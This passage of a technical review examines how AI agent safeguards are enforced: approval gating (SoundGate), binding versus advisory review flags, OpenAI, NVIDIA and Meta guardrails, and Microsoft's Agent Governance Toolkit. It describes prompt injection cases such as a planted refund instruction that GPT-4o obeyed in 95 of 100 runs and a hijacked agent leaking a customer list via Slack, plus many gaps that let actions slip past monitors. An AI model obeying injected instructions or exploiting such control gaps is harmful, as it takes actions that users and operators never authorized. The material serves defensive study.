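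An attacker can also induce the pattern. Khan planted a refund instruction in a support ticket, and GPT-4o requested the refund alongside harmless lookups in 95 of 100 runs. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 7, and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did.

There is less evidence from real use. Khan collected 13 public bug reports about stop controls: five about parallel approvals, six about repeated work and two about cancellation. None describes an action that went ahead while a person was deciding. Khan suggests that operators may not have noticed such actions, but the problem may also still be rare.

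### SoundGate and what it costs

Khan's repair, SoundGate, is a small program that runs outside the framework. Before a tool acts, a wrapper sends SoundGate three facts: which run the action belongs to, a key that identifies the action, and whether it needs approval. SoundGate refuses the action if someone has cancelled the run, if a person has rejected the action, or if SoundGate has already released the same action. Otherwise, SoundGate holds the action if it needs approval and releases it if it doesn't, and the tool acts only after a release.

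In the lamp example, the deposit would wait at SoundGate while Carol decided, and her rejection would stop it permanently. If LangGraph ran the node again, SoundGate would recognise the key and refuse a second payment. It would also refuse a payment attempted by a worker thread that kept running after a cancellation.

But SoundGate does not track whether a run is paused. It releases an action immediately unless someone has marked it as needing approval, even while Carol is considering a request from another branch. The shop therefore still has to mark the deposit, and a developer who remembered to do that could probably have held the deposit with a second `interrupt()` just before the payment. SoundGate's clearer advantages are that it blocks repeated and late actions and works the same way under every framework.

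SoundGate, whose Python wrapper is 22 lines long, blocked every failure Khan had reproduced in the six frameworks, and none of the 1,200 live runs with it in place leaked. In a test on 20 τ-bench tasks, it also released all 20 legitimate actions, adding a median delay of 1.1 milliseconds to each. When SoundGate writes each decision to disk before replying, so that a crash cannot erase it, the delay rises to roughly 7–11 milliseconds. In this mode, it handled about 12,000 actions per second from 128 simultaneous clients.

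The evidence that the admission logic works is unusually strong. Khan proved its safety properties for a model of the program, then ran the real code and the model side by side for 12 million operations and found no difference. Random testing and model checking had earlier exposed two bugs, one of which could release the same action twice.

All of this applies only to actions that pass through SoundGate. A tool without the wrapper acts as before, so the main work in adopting SoundGate is finding every tool that can change something, which is the complete mediation problem again. Khan's best answer is to have the Linux kernel block all network connections except the one to SoundGate. A forgotten tool then fails with a network error instead of sending the payment unchecked. Actions through files or local connections need further restrictions, and Khan hasn't built equivalents for other operating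 systems. SoundGate also cannot recall a payment it has released, and when it is down, the actions it controls stop.

The test results apply to specific releases, and LangGraph is the only framework Khan tested in two. LangChain's documentation now covers features that require version 1.2.12, five patch releases after a version Khan tested, and it still describes nodes restarting from the beginning. A new test would be needed to determine whether the newer version still leaks actions from other branches.

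### Detecting a problem and acting on it

Many agents replace a human reviewer with a second call to a language model. The agent writes a plan, the model reviews it, and the agent revises the plan in response. In the designs examined in *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (Wang, 2026), when the review flags a step as dangerous, the software adds the warning to the agent's context and carries on.

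Wang separates two probabilities that most evaluations combine: the probability *d* that the review flags a malicious step, and the probability *e* that the software halts after a flag. The chance of stopping the attack in one round is *d* × *e*, so the chance that it survives is 1 − *d* × *e*. The table gives the chance of survival for different values of *d* and *e*.

| Detection (*d*) | No flags acted on (*e* = 0) | Half acted on (*e* = 0.5) | All acted on (*e* = 1) |
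|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 75% | 50% |
| 71% | 100% | 64.5% | 29% |
| 99% | 100% | 50.5% | 1% |

Each extra percentage point of detection lowers the survival rate by *e* percentage points. When *e* is zero, raising detection from 50% to 99% does not change the survival rate, so a company in this position should connect the flag to a halt before it pays for a better detector.

Wang tested whether an attack succeeds less often when a reviewer's flags are binding, meaning they stop the run, than when they are advisory. The reviewer was the same in both conditions. Wang inserted a malicious step into the agent's plan and put it back after every revision. Across a mixed set of models, the attack succeeded in 48.3% of runs with advisory flags and 10.8% with binding flags. In separate tests of five commercial models, success rates ranged from 26.4% to 58.0% with advisory flags and were at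 most 2.0% with binding flags. Binding flags stopped only 4 of 250 harmless tasks.

On a larger set of 200 tasks, the attack success rate similarly fell from 58.0% to 5.3%. The main exception was Grok-4.3, where 31.7% of attacks still succeeded because its reviews often contained no verdict that the software could parse. Grok-4 had the same problem on AgentDojo, a standard benchmark for prompt injection, where 47.3% of attacks still succeeded.

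These experiments are good evidence for binding flags, but they fit Wang's formula less well than Wang says. The measured detection rate was about 71%. If the formula were complete, an attack success rate of 48.3% with advisory flags would imply that the software acted on 73% of flags, but Wang argues that it acted on almost none. More likely, many attacks failed for other reasons, which the formula leaves out. If 48.3% is the success rate with no enforcement, stopping 71% of those attacks would leave 14%, reasonably close to the observed 10.8%. Wang also treats 10.8% as confirming a predicted minimum of 29%, although it is well below that. The minimum applies to one round of review, and the attacks had to survive several.

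Wang's Audit Enforcement Specification has three requirements:

- **Binding flags:** a safety flag must stop the run.
- **A tested reviewer:** developers must measure how often a model misses harmful steps before relying on it. In Wang's tests of ten open models, miss rates ranged from 1% to 99%, and larger models were not reliably better.
- **A way to resolve unclear verdicts:** the software must turn hedged or malformed reviews into a decision to halt or continue. Wang trained a small model to do this, which cut attack success on ambiguous reviews from 15.0% with keyword rules to 0.71%.

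The trained model learned from synthetic reviews, and when given one kind of ambiguous review, it halted every harmless task. Prompting the same model without the extra training already reduced attack success to 2.63%. The evaluation counted any output other than "HALT" or "CONTINUE" as "CONTINUE". This is a fail-open design, though Wang calls it conservative. Even with binding flags, an attacker who could try eight versions of an attack got past the best of four defences more than half the time.

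### How far Wang's conclusion reaches

The evidence is narrower than Wang's claims that every major framework tested has this flaw and that no deployed framework meets any of the three requirements. Three of the five "frameworks" (Reflexion, ReAct and Tree-of-Thoughts) are published designs for agent loops. For the other two, AutoGen 0.2.38 and LangChain 0.2.16, Wang read the code and then built simulations. Both versions are old, and Microsoft has since replaced AutoGen.

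At least one current framework, OpenAI's Agents SDK, provides guardrails that raise an exception and block the request when a check fails. CrewAI's `HookAborted` lets developers do the same for a single tool call. A written critique still stops nothing unless code acts on it, and the older designs Wang examined leave developers to write that code.

The attack was also hard to carry out because it required write access to the agent's plan. Wang also tested putting the malicious instruction in a tool's output, where an outside attacker could more plausibly place it, and only 1.8% of those attacks succeeded even with advisory flags. The "collapse" in the title refers to a simulation by the company Emergence AI in which unsupervised agents turned to crime or starved. Wang cites the simulation as an analogy, and the experiments do not test whether ignored flags caused those failures.

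A binding flag must also come before the action it is meant to stop. OpenAI lets developers run a guardrail before the agent starts or in parallel with it, and recommends running it before when starting the agent would be too costly or risky. In parallel mode, the agent may already be working when the guardrail flags a problem, so the halt can come too late for the same reason Carol's rejection did.

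## Guardrails that judge text

In the TypeScript version of OpenAI's Agents SDK, guardrails run in parallel with the agent by default, so the agent may already have run tools when a guardrail triggers, according to OpenAI's *Guardrails*. NVIDIA and Meta also publish guardrails that read text and return a verdict. How much any of these guardrails can prevent depends on which text they receive and when.

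### OpenAI's input, output and tool guardrails

A guardrail in the SDK is a function that the developer writes. It can search the text for a fixed string, such as the "sk-" at the start of many secret keys, or use another model to evaluate the text. An input guardrail receives the same input as the agent and runs only for the first agent in a workflow. An output guardrail receives the final answer and runs only for the agent that produces it. A violation of either stops the run.

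Suppose the online shop has a front-desk agent that reads each customer's first message and hands refund cases to a refund agent, which looks up the delivery note, issues the refund and writes the reply. An input guardrail on the refund agent never runs, because that agent isn't first. An output guardrail on the front-desk agent never runs either, because the refund agent writes the final answer. An output guardrail on the refund agent runs only after the agent has issued the refund. Neither kind of guardrail checks the delivery note when it arrives, because it is a tool's output, not the user's message.

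Tool guardrails fill much of this gap. They run on every call to the function tool they are attached to, whichever agent makes it. One check finishes before the tool executes and can allow the call, skip it and send the model a message, or stop the whole run. A second check can replace the tool's output before the model receives it.

However, these guardrails do not cover the SDK's built-in tools for running shell commands, controlling a computer and patching files, or the tools that OpenAI hosts. Leaving out the shell is a serious omission because it is probably the tool that most needs a check. A newer version of OpenAI's documentation adds handoffs between agents to the exceptions. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* advises developers not to rely on input and output guardrails alone and to put validation next to the tool that causes the side effect.

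Neither guide covers what the SDK does when a guardrail function crashes. For cybersecurity work, OpenAI tells developers to fail closed if a reviewer times out or becomes unavailable. OpenAI's separate library of ready-made checks, also called Guardrails, failed open by default, according to its 2025 documentation. If a check could not run, for example because the developer had entered an invalid model name, the library reported no violation and continued. OpenAI called this behavior "Fail-Safe Mode".

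### NVIDIA NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source library that sits between an application and its model. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* describes checks, called rails, at several stages. Input rails check the user's message, retrieval rails filter documents from a knowledge base, and output rails check the model's reply. Dialog rails steer the conversation, and execution rails check custom actions. A rail can use fixed rules, a classifier or a language model. In a workflow with several agents, the library covers only the agents whose model calls the application sends through it.

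Input rails normally finish before the model starts. According to NVIDIA's *AI Runtime Security FAQ*, an optional setting runs both at once and discards the model's reply if a rail blocks the message. This saves time without the risk of OpenAI's parallel mode, because the application, which runs the tools, doesn't receive tool calls from a discarded reply. Streamed text is less safe because, depending on a setting, the user can receive part of an answer before an output rail blocks it.

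The larger gap is in checking tool results. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* warns that these results skip the input rails and that the library treats them as trusted by default. In NVIDIA's demonstration, a lookup tool returns "BOMB ME" as a customer's ID. The model typically repeats the phrase to the user when there is only an input rail, but the library returns a refusal once an output rail is added.

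That remedy works because the bad content reappears in the reply. A malicious delivery note could instead cause a refund, and the reply containing the refund call might have no objectionable text, or no text at all. In IORails, the faster of the library's two engines, a reply with only tool calls skips the text output rails.

IORails has separate rails for tool calls. According to NVIDIA's *Tool Calling*, they check whether the application declared the tool and whether the arguments match its schema. LangGraph's default checks are similar. With only these checks, a refund of $5,000 passes as easily as one of $50. Another IORails rail checks that each tool result belongs to an earlier call, but it doesn't judge the result's content.

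These tool rails fail closed, but a developer can accidentally disable them by misspelling a rail's name in the configuration. The library then falls back to its older engine, LLMRails, and only logs a warning. Setting `require_iorails=True` makes it raise an error instead. NVIDIA's documentation is inconsistent about whether the older engine supports these rails. *Tool Calling* describes them as unavailable there, while *Engine Feature Support* lists tool validation for both engines.

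NVIDIA sets no library-wide rule for how rails handle failures. Some fail open and others fail closed, depending on the engine and the outside service, and developers must define this behaviour themselves for custom actions. NVIDIA recommends testing each required check with timeouts, malformed results and unavailable services.

### Llama Guard and LlamaFirewall

Meta's Llama Guard 4 is a 12-billion-parameter language model that classifies other models' prompts and replies. It outputs "safe" or "unsafe" and, after "unsafe", lists the categories violated. Meta's *Llama Guard 4 12B* lists 14 categories, including violent crimes, hate, self-harm and abuse of code interpreters. The application controls which agents' messages are sent to the classifier, whether a tool call waits for the answer, and what happens if the classifier is unavailable.

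LlamaFirewall, also from Meta, is a framework that runs several scanners:

- **PromptGuard 2** is a small classifier that looks for explicit attempts to override a model's instructions, in user messages or in content from outside.
- **AlignmentCheck**, which Meta describes as experimental, has a larger language model read the record of the agent's actions and compare it with the user's goal. (Other systems use a model judge to compare a single tool call with the task.)
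- **CodeShield** applies fixed patterns to the code an agent writes and looks for known security weaknesses.

In LlamaFirewall, the developer assigns scanners to kinds of message, such as user, tool or assistant messages, and calls a `scan` function, which returns a verdict to allow, block or ask for human review. Meta's *How to use LlamaFirewall* shows `scan` as an ordinary function call, so the application has to call it before the tool runs and then follow the verdict. Otherwise, a "block" is only advisory, like the flags in Wang's experiments.

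Coverage also depends on which messages each scanner is assigned to. Meta's preset for chatbots scans user and system messages for prompt injection. A developer who reused it for an agent that reads web pages would need to add tool messages, because they contain the pages. Meta's usage guide does not cover what happens when a scanner fails. This omission matters most for AlignmentCheck, because its standard setup sends requests to an outside company's service.

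### What the measurements cover

*LlamaFirewall* (Chennabasappa, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2025) tested the scanners on recorded AgentDojo runs in which ten language models each attempted 97 tasks with and without an injected instruction. The attack success rate fell from 17.63% without scanners to 1.75% with PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck together, a 90% reduction.

The same method also shows how much the scanners interfere with harmless tasks. Agents completed 47.73% of these tasks without scanners and 42.68% with both, a relative drop of 10.6%. Nearly all of the drop came from AlignmentCheck. Chennabasappa and colleagues call it modest, but it might be too large for a shop that relies on an agent to process orders.

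Independent researchers have tested some of the same models. *GuardrailAgent* presents a rival defence and compares it with Llama Guard 4 on ten kinds of jailbreak (prompts meant to make a model ignore its safety training). *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026) measures how often detectors flag harmless tool outputs that agents read. The table includes results from both papers. The percentages for AgentDojo recordings come from the calculation above.

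| Guardrail | Test set | Measured by | Interception rate | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 | In-house English replies | Meta | 69% | 11% |
| Llama Guard 4 | Ten kinds of jailbreak; separate harmless prompts | *GuardrailAgent* (2026) | 49% to 100%, by attack | 0.1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | Private English jailbreak set | Chennabasappa and colleagues | 97.5% | 1% |
| PromptGuard 2 (86M) | AgentDojo recordings | Chennabasappa and colleagues | 57% | 1.5% |
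| PromptGuard 2 (both sizes) | Harmless AgentDojo tool outputs | *Passing the Test You Trained On* | Not applicable | 0.6% and 0.0% |
| AlignmentCheck | Meta's set of 300 attacks and 300 harmless scenarios | Chennabasappa and colleagues | Over 80% | Under 4% |
| AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo recordings | Chennabasappa and colleagues | 84% | 9.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 and AlignmentCheck | AgentDojo recordings | Chennabasappa and colleagues | 90% | 10.6% |

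These numbers depend heavily on the test set. Llama Guard 4 flagged 11% of harmless texts in one test and 0.1% in another. Meta's 69% is an average over the first 13 hazard categories and leaves out code interpreter abuse, the category closest to what agents do with tools. In seven other languages, the classifier caught only 43% of harmful replies. The AgentDojo recordings contain only one style of attack, and Chennabasappa and colleagues warn that PromptGuard 2 may not be enough against more varied attacks.

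Tests on ordinary text poorly predict how often a detector will interrupt an agent. The detector ProtectAI v2 flagged 0.5% of web pages but 30.1% of harmless tool outputs in AgentDojo, enough to stop 69.1% of the tasks. Meta's competing detector, PromptGuard 2, flagged far fewer of the same outputs, which supports Meta's decision to make it less prone to flagging text. But when attacks are rare, most alarms can be false even with a low false-positive rate.

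OpenAI's SDK and NeMo Guardrails have no comparable scores because their accuracy depends on the checks a developer adds. NVIDIA says this about NeMo Guardrails and tells developers to measure their own configuration. Meta's figures all date from 2025, and the recorded agents used models that are now old. Results on fixed test sets may not hold against attackers who adapt to the guardrail.

### Why text alone cannot settle authorization

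Suppose the refund agent receives the message "Please refund $50 for payment 1042." If Bob made that payment and his lamp arrived broken, the refund is authorized. If somebody else made the payment, or the shop has already refunded it, the refund is unauthorized. The message is the same in each case, so a classifier given only its text must return the same result and will sometimes be wrong.

Better training cannot remove the errors a text classifier makes when authorized and unauthorized requests have the same wording. If a share *p* of the requests with a given wording are authorized, the classifier's error rate on them is at least the smaller of *p* and 1 − *p*. When 95% are authorized, it makes the fewest errors by allowing them all, including the 5% that should be blocked. A simple program with access to the order database can separate the two groups exactly.

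*AgentTrust* (2026), which promotes a competing tool, similarly objects that Llama Guard judges a shell command that deletes every file on a machine by the surrounding text, not by the irreversibility of the deletion. But irreversibility alone doesn't settle whether to block the command, since the user may want to wipe a disposable test machine.

Harm can also be spread over several steps that each look ordinary, and the benchmark in *AgentHazard* (2026) divides harmful computer tasks this way. Llama Guard 3, the previous version, flagged 4% of the tasks when given the first step and still only 27% when given all the steps together. Its input was limited to descriptions of the steps and did not show an agent carrying them out.

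Meta's first PromptGuard was designed to detect any attempt to redirect an agent, but it raised too many false alarms because it had no information about what the user wanted. Chennabasappa and colleagues therefore narrowed PromptGuard 2 to explicit jailbreak techniques and recommended AlignmentCheck for other attempts. At a 1% false-positive rate on Meta's private English test, the first version detected 21.2% of attacks, while the larger version of PromptGuard 2 detected 97.5%.

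AlignmentCheck has the user's goal, which helps, but it can't determine who made payment 1042 unless the record it reads includes that fact. Even having the relevant facts may not be enough. An experiment in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B and SecAlign, a version of the same model trained to resist prompt injection. It gave each model a tool for sending email and varied how much authority the user had delegated. Under broad delegation, both models correctly sent the email in over 97% of cases. Under restrictive delegation, Llama still sent it 49.8% of the time after a neutral email and 54.0% after one that asserted authority. SecAlign did worse, at 85.1% and 88.2%. The models were acting as agents, not guardrails, and stronger models may do better, but a model judge would have to draw the same distinction.

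The best argument for text classifiers is that they catch harmful content that fixed rules miss. A rule can confirm that the shop's agent is sending a message to Bob's own address, but it can't easily determine whether the message threatens him or encourages him to hurt himself, because no list of banned words covers every way to phrase such things. Llama Guard is built to detect this kind of content. PromptGuard 2 also more than halved successful attacks in the AgentDojo recordings without any tool-specific rules.

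This is a good reason to use classifiers, but not to let them approve refunds. NVIDIA likewise tells developers to keep authorization in the application or service that owns the protected resource.

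## Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit

Microsoft released the Agent Governance Toolkit as open-source software on 2 April 2026. It is for companies that have many agents and don't want to rewrite their authorization rules in every application, where their security teams can't easily find or change them. The toolkit's core is a policy engine that checks an agent's actions against written rules before they run. Microsoft's launch post, *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit*, calls this engine a kernel for AI agents. The comparison is generous, because processor hardware stops ordinary programs from going around an operating system's kernel, but nothing similar protects a software library from other code in the same program.

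### The packages

The toolkit had seven packages at launch. Writing from a Microsoft account a week later, mosiddi (2026), in *Agent Governance Toolkit*, listed nine:

| Package | What it does |
|---|---|
| Agent OS | Checks each action against written policies |
| Agent Mesh | Gives agents cryptographic identities and trust scores, and secures messages between them |
| Agent Hypervisor | Sorts agents into privilege levels called execution rings and reverses failed multi-step work |
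| Agent Runtime | Supervises running agents and provides a kill switch |
| Agent SRE | Sets reliability targets and cuts off failing components |
| Agent Compliance | Grades a deployment against frameworks such as the EU AI Act |
| Agent Marketplace | Signs and verifies plugins |
| Agent Lightning | Applies policies while a model trains by reinforcement learning |
| Integrations | Connects the toolkit to more than 20 agent frameworks |

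Teams can install the packages separately. The smallest setup takes three lines of Python, which load the policy engine and a folder of rules. This setup includes none of the identity checks, rings or reliability controls.

### From tool call to audit log

In one of mosiddi's examples, an agent tries to delete a user's record. An adapter intercepts the call through an extension point in the agent's framework, such as middleware in Microsoft Agent Framework or a plugin in Google's ADK. Microsoft lists callback handlers as the extension point for LangChain, but Mellafe Zuvic found that they cannot block a call, so a LangChain adapter needs another way to stop the tool.

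Agent OS receives the action's name, its arguments, and a context containing the agent's ID and policies. In the example, one policy forbids writing, another allows at most 100 calls a minute, and a third requires two people to approve any deletion within 30 minutes. The engine first compares the call with patterns the developer configured. A classifier then estimates the action's purpose. If the purpose appears to be destroying data, sending data out or gaining privileges, the engine can block the call, ask a human or lower the agent's trust level.

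In this example, one policy forbids the deletion and another permits it with two approvals. Microsoft says the toolkit's .NET version has a setting for resolving such conflicts. If the setting gives precedence to any denial, the deletion fails even if two people would have approved it. If it gives precedence to the highest-priority rule, the approval rule may apply instead.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance Toolkit Threat Model* puts identity, rings and monitoring after the policy and approval checks. An agent's ring depends on its trust score, which runs from 0 to 1,000 and falls over time unless the agent earns positive signals. New agents start in Ring 3, where they run in a sandbox and can only read data. A score of 400 gives an agent the standard tools for its task, and 700 lets it coordinate other agents. At 900, it enters Ring 0, with full system access and permission to modify policies.

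Developers can change these thresholds and should probably start with Ring 0. A long record of good behavior is weak evidence of what an agent will do after it reads a malicious web page. An agent that can edit its own policies also breaks Anderson's rule that a program must not be able to alter the check applied to it.

If the call passes, the tool runs and the toolkit logs the decision. When a later step in the same workflow fails, the hypervisor can run "compensating actions", which are meant to undo the earlier steps in reverse order. mosiddi gives the example of an agent that drafts an email, sends it and then fails to update the customer database. Software can delete the draft but can't reliably unsend the email. Agent SRE tracks how often each agent breaks policy and restricts its capabilities when the rate exceeds 1%.

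### The Agent Control Specification

Microsoft (2026) added the Agent Control Specification (ACS) to the toolkit on 2 June. It gives developers a standard way to connect policies to an agent, so they can keep the same rules when they change frameworks. Microsoft's *Agent Control Specification* describes ACS as the policy layer for version 5.0 of the toolkit and labels it a public preview. *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents* (2026) describes a separate Agent Control Standard, also abbreviated ACS, from the security organization OWASP.

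ACS defines eight interception points. Two mark the start and end of a session. The other six follow the agent's loop: the user's input, the full context before the model receives it, the model's reply, each tool call before it runs, each tool result before it returns to the model, and the final answer.

At each point, the host (the program that runs the agent) sends ACS a snapshot of the current situation. ACS turns this into a policy input, which according to Microsoft includes:

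- **The interception point**, such as "before a tool call".
- **The policy target**, which is the item to check, such as the tool's arguments.
- **The snapshot**, which can include the user's role, earlier tool calls and approvals.
- **Annotations**, which are evidence from classifiers, language-model judges or services that look for sensitive data.
- **Tool details**, such as the tool's name, clearance and security labels.

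ACS collects evidence before it runs the policy, so a rule can deny a message that a classifier such as Llama Guard has flagged. Microsoft calls ACS deterministic, but this only means that the same inputs and evidence produce the same verdict. If a model judge misreads a message, ACS will still apply the rule to the incorrect evidence.

The host receives one of five verdicts. It may proceed after "allow". It may also proceed after "warn", but records or displays a warning. It must block the action after "deny" and ask for approval after "escalate". It replaces the target with a modified version after "transform".

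Microsoft's *Tutorial 55* demonstrates three of these verdicts with an agent that sends email. A policy written in the rule language Rego runs before the email tool. An email that tells a customer "Your case is ready" matches no restriction, so it is sent. When the agent adds the tracking token "TRACK-123", ACS returns "transform" and the customer receives the email without the token. When the agent writes to an address at example.net, ACS returns "deny" and the tool never runs.

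The rules in this example are cruder than they appear. The policy is supposed to block external recipients, but it checks only for example.net and allows everything else by default, so an email to any other outside domain would go through. The redaction rule replaces the whole body of any email containing "TRACK-" with one fixed sentence, so a long email about a delayed order would lose all its other text. These shortcuts are fine in a tutorial, but developers often copy tutorial code into their own systems.

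ACS fails closed when an error occurs during evaluation. For example, it denies the call if the manifest (the file that connects policies to interception points) gives the wrong location for the tool's name. A missing rule doesn't cause an error, so this protection doesn't apply. The email to another outside domain goes out because no rule blocks it and the policy correctly returns "allow".

The host also has to enforce the verdict. The tutorial uses a helper called `run_tool()`, which runs the tool only if ACS permits it. A developer can also request a verdict directly and write the code that acts on it. If that code ignores a denial, the verdict is as ineffective as the advisory flags in Wang's experiments.

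Microsoft ran its own test comparing a defensive prompt with an ACS rule that withheld tool results about customers in sensitive risk tiers. The prompt reduced policy violations from 8% to 6%, the rule reduced them to zero, and neither interfered with permitted behavior. But the rule treats a record with no risk tier as "standard", so the zero violations depend on every data source supplying a risk tier.

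### A database read and a Slack message

Suppose an agent may read a company's database and post messages in Slack, the workplace chat service. Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries*, an unusually candid account of what the toolkit does not do, explains how this can go wrong:

1. The agent calls `read_database` and requests the customer list. The policy allows this tool, so the call runs.
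2. The customer list enters the model's context.
3. The agent calls `send_slack_message` with the list as the text and a public channel as the destination. The policy allows this tool too, so the message goes out.

Everyone in the channel can now read the customer list, and the audit log shows two allowed actions. The engine applied its rules correctly to each call, but it does not connect them, and the second was dangerous only because of the first. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* criticizes conventional authorization systems for the same reason, since they evaluate one request at a time.

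Microsoft suggests searching outgoing text for patterns typical of personal data. This would catch a list of email addresses, but probably not a summary that names the company's ten largest customers. Microsoft also suggests limiting the number of tool calls. The leak takes only two calls, so a limit low enough to stop it would make the agent nearly useless.

ACS can prevent the leak if the host labels the session "confidential" after the database read and includes that label in the snapshot before the Slack call. The manifest gives the Slack tool a lower clearance, so the policy can compare the label with the clearance and deny the call. Microsoft gives a similar example, in which a Slack token is safe for posting a meeting summary but dangerous once the agent has read a confidential document.

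ACS keeps no state between calls that could affect a later verdict, so the policy has only the session state that the host supplies. If the host doesn't label the database read, the Slack call arrives with no sign that anything confidential came before it. Tether updates its labels itself as the agent reads and writes files. With ACS, a developer has to build that tracking, which is most of the difficulty, or get it from the framework.

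### Ten risks and the limitations page

In December 2025, OWASP published a list of ten security risks for AI agents. At launch, Microsoft described its toolkit as the first to address all ten with deterministic enforcement in under a millisecond. A week later, mosiddi wrote more cautiously that Microsoft had designed it to "help address" them. The table pairs the feature Microsoft named for each risk with a related limit from the toolkit's limitations page or threat model.

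| OWASP risk | Toolkit feature | Documented limit |
|---|---|---|
| Goal hijacking | Intent classifier | Does not detect indirect prompt injection |
| Tool misuse | Restricted tools and an MCP gateway | Does not connect calls that are harmless separately |
| Identity abuse | Cryptographic identity and trust scores | Does not track the credentials an agent holds |
| Supply chain | Signed plugins | A plugin can behave unsafely within its permissions |
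| Code execution | Execution rings and resource limits | Does not isolate code through the operating system or hardware |
| Memory poisoning | Majority vote among models | Does not check where retrieved documents came from |
| Insecure communication | Encrypted protocol | Identity formats differ between languages, so rules can miss agents |
| Cascading failures | Circuit breakers and reliability targets | Does not inspect messages within an approved data stream |
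| Exploiting human trust | Approval by several people | Approvers can make unsafe decisions under time pressure |
| Rogue agents | Rings, falling trust scores and a kill switch | Allows every action if no policy is loaded |

The launch claim is true in the sense that Microsoft can name a feature for each risk, but it doesn't cover how often each feature works. A majority vote among models is also hard to call deterministic enforcement.

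Goal hijacking is the weakest entry, because indirect prompt injection is one of the main ways to hijack an agent. The policy engine can still limit the damage. If a malicious document leads an agent to try to delete files, the engine blocks the deletion when the policy forbids it. But a hijacked agent can use any tool its policy allows, as in the Slack example.

The audit log records what the agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not what happened afterwards. If the online shop's agent requests a refund and the bank later rejects it, the log still shows an allowed action. An auditor would need the bank's records to find out whether Bob got his money.

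An agent can also keep credentials longer than it needs them. In Microsoft's example, an agent receives an email token for one task and keeps it during the next, which doesn't involve email. An attacker who takes over the agent during the second task can use the token. Microsoft recommends using credentials that expire quickly and storing them in a separate secret manager.

The toolkit's most dangerous limit in practice may be its default, which allows every action if a developer installs the toolkit but forgets to load any policies. The dashboard can still show the agent as "governed". By contrast, an error during policy evaluation causes a denial. Microsoft's strict mode fixes the default by blocking every action that no rule explicitly allows.

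Strict mode also helps against tool aliasing. Suppose a policy blocks `delete_file`, and a developer registers the same function as `cleanup`. The policy won't match the new name, but in strict mode `cleanup` needs its own permission before it can run.

### Changes since the limitations page

Microsoft promised several fixes in its limitations page, which it wrote before version 4.0. *Agent Governance Toolkit*, an assessment by the consultancy Rubinlake, lists the main changes up to version 4.1: a command-line tool, a dashboard, stronger cryptography, hardware-protected keys, and policies that depend on time or cost. None of these connects a database read to a later Slack message or verifies the outcome of an action. Rubinlake still lists the sequence problem and undetected prompt injection as risks.

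The planned version 5.0 should help with sequences, because ACS lets policies use labels from earlier steps. The host still has to supply the labels, so this is a partial fix.

Microsoft also planned to use a single identity format from version 4.0. The example code for version 4.0.0 of its .NET package still uses the old format, which suggests that the change was at least incomplete. The sample policy in that package sensibly denies actions by default, but it takes effect only once a developer loads it.

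Microsoft has announced Dynamic Permissions, a feature of its commercial security products that addresses lingering credentials. According to Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026), it gives agents only the authority they need for an approved task, and that authority can shrink or expire when the task changes. Users of the open-source toolkit would still have to set this up themselves.

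### What the speed figures cover

Microsoft advertises policy evaluation in under 0.1 milliseconds for 99% of checks. A third-party summary, *Microsoft Agent Governance Toolkit*, gives a median of 0.012 milliseconds for a single rule. These figures cover only the evaluation of fixed rules. Microsoft lists further delays when agents send each other messages:

| Component | Typical delay | When it applies |
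|---|---|---|
| Policy evaluation | Under 0.1 ms | Every action |
| Signature check | 1–3 ms | Messages between agents |
| Trust score lookup | Under 1 ms | Messages between agents |
| First handshake | 10–50 ms | First message between two agents |
| Network round trip | 1–10 ms | Agents on different machines |

Microsoft summarizes this as 5 to 50 milliseconds for each governed interaction between agents. Adding up the rows gives a slightly wider range, since a first message between machines could take about 12 to 64 milliseconds and later messages about 2 to 14.

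Even 64 milliseconds is short compared with a typical call to a large language model, so speed is not a good reason to avoid the toolkit. But the figures exclude the slowest checks a team might add, such as waiting for a language-model judge to answer or for two human approvals, which may take half an hour.

### What the tests show

The toolkit had more than 9,500 automated tests at launch and later had more than 13,000, according to the third-party summary. These tests run small pieces of code and compare the results with what the developers expected, so they are good at catching changes that accidentally break an existing rule. Microsoft also tests whether different language versions of ACS return the same verdict for the same snapshot, which matters if a company wants to share policies between them.

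But the tests can't show that the behavior the developers expected is the right behavior. In the Slack example, one test could confirm that an allowed database read goes through, and another could confirm that an allowed message does. Both would pass, and the customer list would still leak. Rubinlake also reports that independent testers found 15 ways to bypass the toolkit, although they considered its architecture sound on paper. The number of tests is therefore little evidence of how the toolkit performs against an attacker.

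In *Stateful Governance for Concurrent Agentic Systems*, Peng and Wu (2026) ran an independent test of version 4.1.0 of the toolkit and found a timing problem. Suppose a team can afford one more order, and two agents each request one. The engine checks both requests before either purchase goes through and finds enough money each time, so both agents buy and the team exceeds its budget. Peng and Wu call this a stale authorization, because the facts behind the decision changed before the action took effect.

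Peng and Wu simulated 256 purchasing workflows at a time that shared budgets and stock. With Microsoft's toolkit, an average of 71.6 workflows completed, and 12.6 of those relied on stale authorizations. Human approvals also went stale in 2.6 of the 14.2 workflows that required them. Peng and Wu's own system, MasuGate, completed 70.6 workflows with no stale authorizations.

CostGuard, a component of the toolkit that limits each agent's daily spending, avoided the problem by checking the budget and deducting the cost in a single step. No agent exceeded its limit in any run. The team budgets failed because the policy engine checked them first and the database updated them later.

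Peng and Wu made half the workflows compete for the same budgets and items, so collisions may be much rarer in real use. The simulation also had no language model. A developer could avoid the error by putting the check and the purchase in one database transaction, but would then have to write much of the policy into the application, which the toolkit is supposed to make unnecessary. Microsoft's launch post praises statelessness because it lets companies run many copies of the engine, but a stateless engine leaves someone else to keep shared facts correct.

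Rubinlake found no published examples of the toolkit in production. It also noted that one maintainer had written much of the code and that Microsoft had not yet carried out its plan to move the project to an independent foundation. There is little public evidence on whether the toolkit works in companies, though it may well work in many.

### Inside or outside the agent's process

Microsoft promotes the toolkit's integration with Agent Framework as needing "no sidecars, no proxies". The policy engine runs as middleware in the agent's process, which keeps installation simple and avoids a network delay. Running there also gives the engine direct access to the tool's name and arguments, whichever service the tool contacts.

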